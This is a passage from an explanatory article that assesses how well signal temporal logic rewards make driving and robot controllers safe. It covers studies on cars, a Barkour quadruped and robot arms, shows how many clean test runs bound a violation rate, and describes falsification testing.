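At the simulated car's starting speed of 15 m/s, the extra 20 metres give it about 1.3 seconds more to react. However, the ordinary planner reacted at 50 metres because the researchers had limited its sign detection to that range, while the critic received the distance to the sign from up to 100 metres away. Increasing the planner's detection range might have gained the same 1.3 seconds without any training. The heat maps show only the critic's estimate for each position, not whether the car changed lane in time.

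The other evidence is weaker still. Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts the return:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G),

where G is the actual return and V is the critic's estimate. For R_G1 it rose to about 0.9, which is good, but a critic can predict very accurately that a car will tailgate. Over the same training run, the average reward for R_G1 fell from about 300 to 150 and stayed there. Huang and colleagues suggest early overfitting as a possible cause. Because the reward includes progress, the curve can't show whether the car kept a worse distance or just covered less ground.

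Huang and colleagues conclude that their method increases safety and compliance, but they give no violation or collision rates. Even a low collision rate would not have shown that the specification made the controller safer, because the planner checks paths for collisions before it chooses one. A better test would use recordings kept out of training to compare how often three planners pass a sign in the wrong lane: the ordinary planner with a 100-metre detection range, one with a critic trained on the robustness score, and one with a critic trained on a plain penalty for being in the wrong lane near a sign.

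### Other driving studies

Reporting the formula's own score is an old habit in this field. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested an adaptive cruise control behind a simulated car that sped up and braked erratically in an attempt to cause a crash. Their software learned to predict how the cars would move, then searched for the actions with the highest robustness score. The formula was

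eventually always( 15 < gap < 50 ).

Over 30 runs, the score averaged 7.7 out of a possible 17.5, with a spread of 5.5. If the spread is a standard deviation and the scores are normally distributed, about 8% of runs would score below zero and so violate the formula. Kapoor and colleagues describe the scores as consistently positive, but they don't report the share of runs that satisfied the formula, which would have settled the question.

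A satisfaction rate would still not have shown that the car was safe. The formula has no time limit, so a car could follow two metres behind for most of the run and satisfy it by dropping back at the end. The study has no collision rate and no hand-written reward for comparison. Kapoor and colleagues provided a much better kind of evidence for two simpler tasks by also scoring their controllers on the tasks' standard rewards, which they had not used in training. A car that had to climb out of a valley averaged 89.1 points, just short of the 90 that counts as solving the task.

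In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) measured a driving model's compliance with traffic rules before and after training on them. They encoded parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and giving way. The model takes a camera image and a route instruction and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver in CARLA. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for satisfying the rules and penalised it for departing from the automated driver's actions.

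With the best of three algorithms, the overall pass rate on about 3,600 images kept out of training rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, averaged over three training runs. Scores for individual rules range from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied).

| Rule | After imitation | After training on rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | about 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.0 | 1.0 |

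The rules may not explain all of the large improvement in giving way. The comparison model was trained without any reinforcement learning. During the second stage, the average throttle error relative to the automated driver also fell from 47% to 19%, so the model got better at imitating that driver too. Dagda and colleagues retrained the model with each rule left out in turn. To fully separate the effect of the rules from that of better imitation, they would also need a version trained on the imitation penalty alone and another with ordinary hand-written penalties.

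For each image in this test, software projected the car's motion a short way ahead and applied the same rule checks as in training. No car actually drove, so no collision could occur. A separate vision model described the scene for those checks, and if it failed to detect a pedestrian, the giving-way rule did not apply. The rule also requires only that the car begin to slow down. A model with a perfect score could therefore miss every deadline in Example A.

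None of these driving studies compared collision counts for the same algorithm trained once on a formula and once on a well-tuned ordinary reward. The ship study came closer because it counted collisions, but its rule-based penalty did not come from the formulas.

### Comparisons on robots

Researchers have run fairer comparisons on simulated robots. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) trained Google's four-legged Barkour robot with PPO, changing only the reward between runs. Their STL reward covered tilt, motor effort, speed and the timing of each gait. Walking, for example, required at least three feet to be on the ground at some moment in every short time window. They compared this reward with the robot's original hand-written one and with reward code written by the language model GPT-5.5.

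Each policy ran 20 times at each of nine target speeds, for 10 seconds a run. The table shows how often the robot's average speed was within 15% of the target.

| Target speed | STL reward | Original reward | GPT-5.5's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.6 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 m/s | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 m/s | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.1 m/s | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The STL reward did no better than the original reward on falls, the outcome closest to safety. Its policy had no falls in 180 runs, and neither did the policy trained on the original reward. The STL reward did improve speed and gait. It was the only reward that produced the intended gait at every speed, which the researchers judged by watching videos. At 0.3 m/s, its policy also used nearly twice as much energy per metre as the policy trained on the original reward.

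The experiment also isolated the effect of including past time steps in the STL reward. When the reward used only a single time step, the robot held its target speed in every run but did not reliably use the right gait. It used the right gait reliably when the window was ten steps or longer. This is good evidence that a reward based on a temporal formula can train a robot to follow a timing pattern that speed measurements don't capture, though the pattern was a gait and not a safety deadline.

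The tuning was uneven. Atasever and colleagues fitted the STL thresholds to 150 runs by three specialist policies, one for each speed range, and those specialists had learned from a revised hand-written reward. The original reward in the comparison had not been adapted to high speeds in this way.

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows how much a baseline can change. A newer language model, GPT-5.6, wrote the comparison reward for the same robot. The policy trained on it held every speed up to 2.1 m/s without falling, whereas the comparison policy in the first study had fallen in every run from 1.9 m/s upwards. The follow-up's other policies never fell either. Other details may have differed between the studies, but someone who read only the first would have badly underestimated rewards written by language models.

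*Video2STL* starts with a video of a task. A vision-language model drafts STL formulas with the numbers left blank, and software fills in the numbers from successful robot runs. The researchers compared this method with each task's hand-written reward on four simulated robot-arm tasks, using the same algorithm and training budget. They tested each policy on 128 episodes and counted the successes.

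| Task | STL reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | 93% | 84% |
| Stack one cube on another | 95% | 52% |
| Place a sphere | 75% | 55% |
| Stand a peg upright | 5% | 47% |
| Average | 67.0% | 59.5% |

(The 84% follows from the other hand-written figures and their average.)

The peg task failed because the fitted formula counted the peg as upright up to a tilt of 15.9 degrees, but the peg topples beyond 11.8. The robot could therefore earn reward for releasing a peg that was about to fall. Unlike the benchmark, the formula also required the robot to let go. The researchers found the mistake because the benchmark had its own definition of success, whereas measuring only how often the robot satisfied the fitted formula could have hidden it.

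On this evidence, an STL reward can work better than a hand-written one for completing a task, but the hand-written rewards usually did better on the 12 benchmark tasks described earlier. Neither quadruped study found a difference in falls between policies trained on the two kinds of reward.

There is less evidence from hardware. Li and colleagues (2016) trained a toaster robot on a formula, and it succeeded in all 10 trials. Jagabathula and colleagues gave a timed task to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, which had to stay in one region from second 15 to second 20 and then reach another between seconds 33 and 35. They compared their method with others by the features each supports, not by violation rates. Both quadruped comparisons took place entirely in simulation, as did every experiment in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025).

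### How many clean runs are enough

A test with no violations sets only an upper limit on the true violation rate. If each run independently violates the requirement with probability p, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For 100 clean runs,

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03.

A controller that fails in 3% of runs has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. For a larger number of runs, n, the limit is close to 3/n.

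| Clean runs | Highest true violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 (the toaster robot) | 26% |
| 20 (the quadruped at one speed) | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 180 (the quadruped at all speeds) | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Three million runs of 10 seconds add up to 347 days. A thousand simulators running in real time would finish in about eight hours, but a single physical robot would need almost a year without a break or a failure. For cars, the same arithmetic applies to distance. American drivers cover about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, so a car would need to drive about 2.4 million km without one to show at 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher.

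A single violation raises the limit considerably. With one violation in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

Comparing two controllers can take thousands of runs when violations are rare. Suppose a formula halves the violation rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 2,300 runs of each controller. With 180 runs each, they would expect about four violations from one and two from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

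A run counts only if it triggers the requirement, and these calculations assume that such runs are independent. The 3,600 images in Dagda and colleagues' test came from recorded drives, where neighbouring frames look alike, so they provide less evidence than 3,600 independent tests would. Extra test runs also can't show how much the result would vary if the policy were retrained.

A limit also applies only to the conditions tested. The quadruped with the STL reward never fell on flat ground in its main test, but it completed only 9 of 20 runs up a 5-degree slope and 4 of 20 up shallow stairs.

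### Searching for violations

Falsification searches for scenarios in which the controller violates its specification, whereas random testing mostly runs scenarios that the controller handles easily. Engineers choose which features of a scenario may vary, such as speeds, distances and road grip. Software then simulates a scenario, calculates the robustness score or another margin, and changes the scenario to make the margin smaller. It repeats this until the margin becomes negative, which means it has found a violation.

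Take a car in Example A that always brakes as hard as the road allows. Its speed v can be anything from 0 to 10 m/s, and the road allows braking a of between 4 and 8 m/s². The car meets the deadline with a margin of

2 − v/a seconds.

If speed and available braking are chosen at random, 2.5% of runs violate the deadline, so random testing needs 40 runs on average to find a violation. A search might start at 5 m/s on a road that allows braking at 6 m/s², where the margin is 1.2 seconds. Raising the speed to 9 m/s cuts the margin to 0.5 seconds. Reducing the available braking to 4.4 m/s² then makes it slightly negative, so the third run violates the deadline. The advantage over random testing can be far greater when a violation requires a rare combination of many conditions.

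The search also produces a specific scenario that engineers can replay and use to fix the controller. It doesn't measure how often that scenario occurs, because the software deliberately searches for failures. If the search finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may have missed a fault. It can easily miss one when small changes to the scenario don't change the score. If no pedestrian appears, for example, small changes in speed do not affect whether the car satisfies Example A, so the score doesn't guide the software towards adding a pedestrian.

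The choice of formula also affects which crashes a search can find. A search for violations of R_G1 would miss a crash during the 3-second exemption, while a search for collisions could find it. Engineers must also exclude impossible scenarios, such as a pedestrian who appears one metre in front of a fast car, or the search will keep returning crashes that no controller could avoid.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, point out that engineers usually apply falsification after training, when it offers no way to repair the policy. Their method instead uses failures during training. It trains a policy on a set of scenarios, then tests it on new ones drawn at random from a defined range of starting states and disturbances. If the policy breaks a safety limit or performs worse than claimed in a scenario,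 the method adds that scenario to the training set and resumes training. Once the policy passes enough new scenarios in a row, the method widens the range and repeats the process.

The final policy comes with a stated range and a guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that its probability of failure within that range is at most ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, this takes about 100 runs without a failure, as calculated above. Curcio and colleagues tried the method on a physical cart-pole system and a small drone, and report that policies from the final, widest range worked better on the hardware than policies from the first stage. The guarantee still depends on how well the simulated disturbances represent the real ones.

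Repeated testing can also make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a team tests a policy on 100 new scenarios, retrains it after any violation and tries again, but the true violation rate stays at 3%. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of finishing without a violation, so the chance of at least one clean result in 20 attempts is about 62%. A report of 100 clean runs therefore needs to include how many earlier versions failed the same test.
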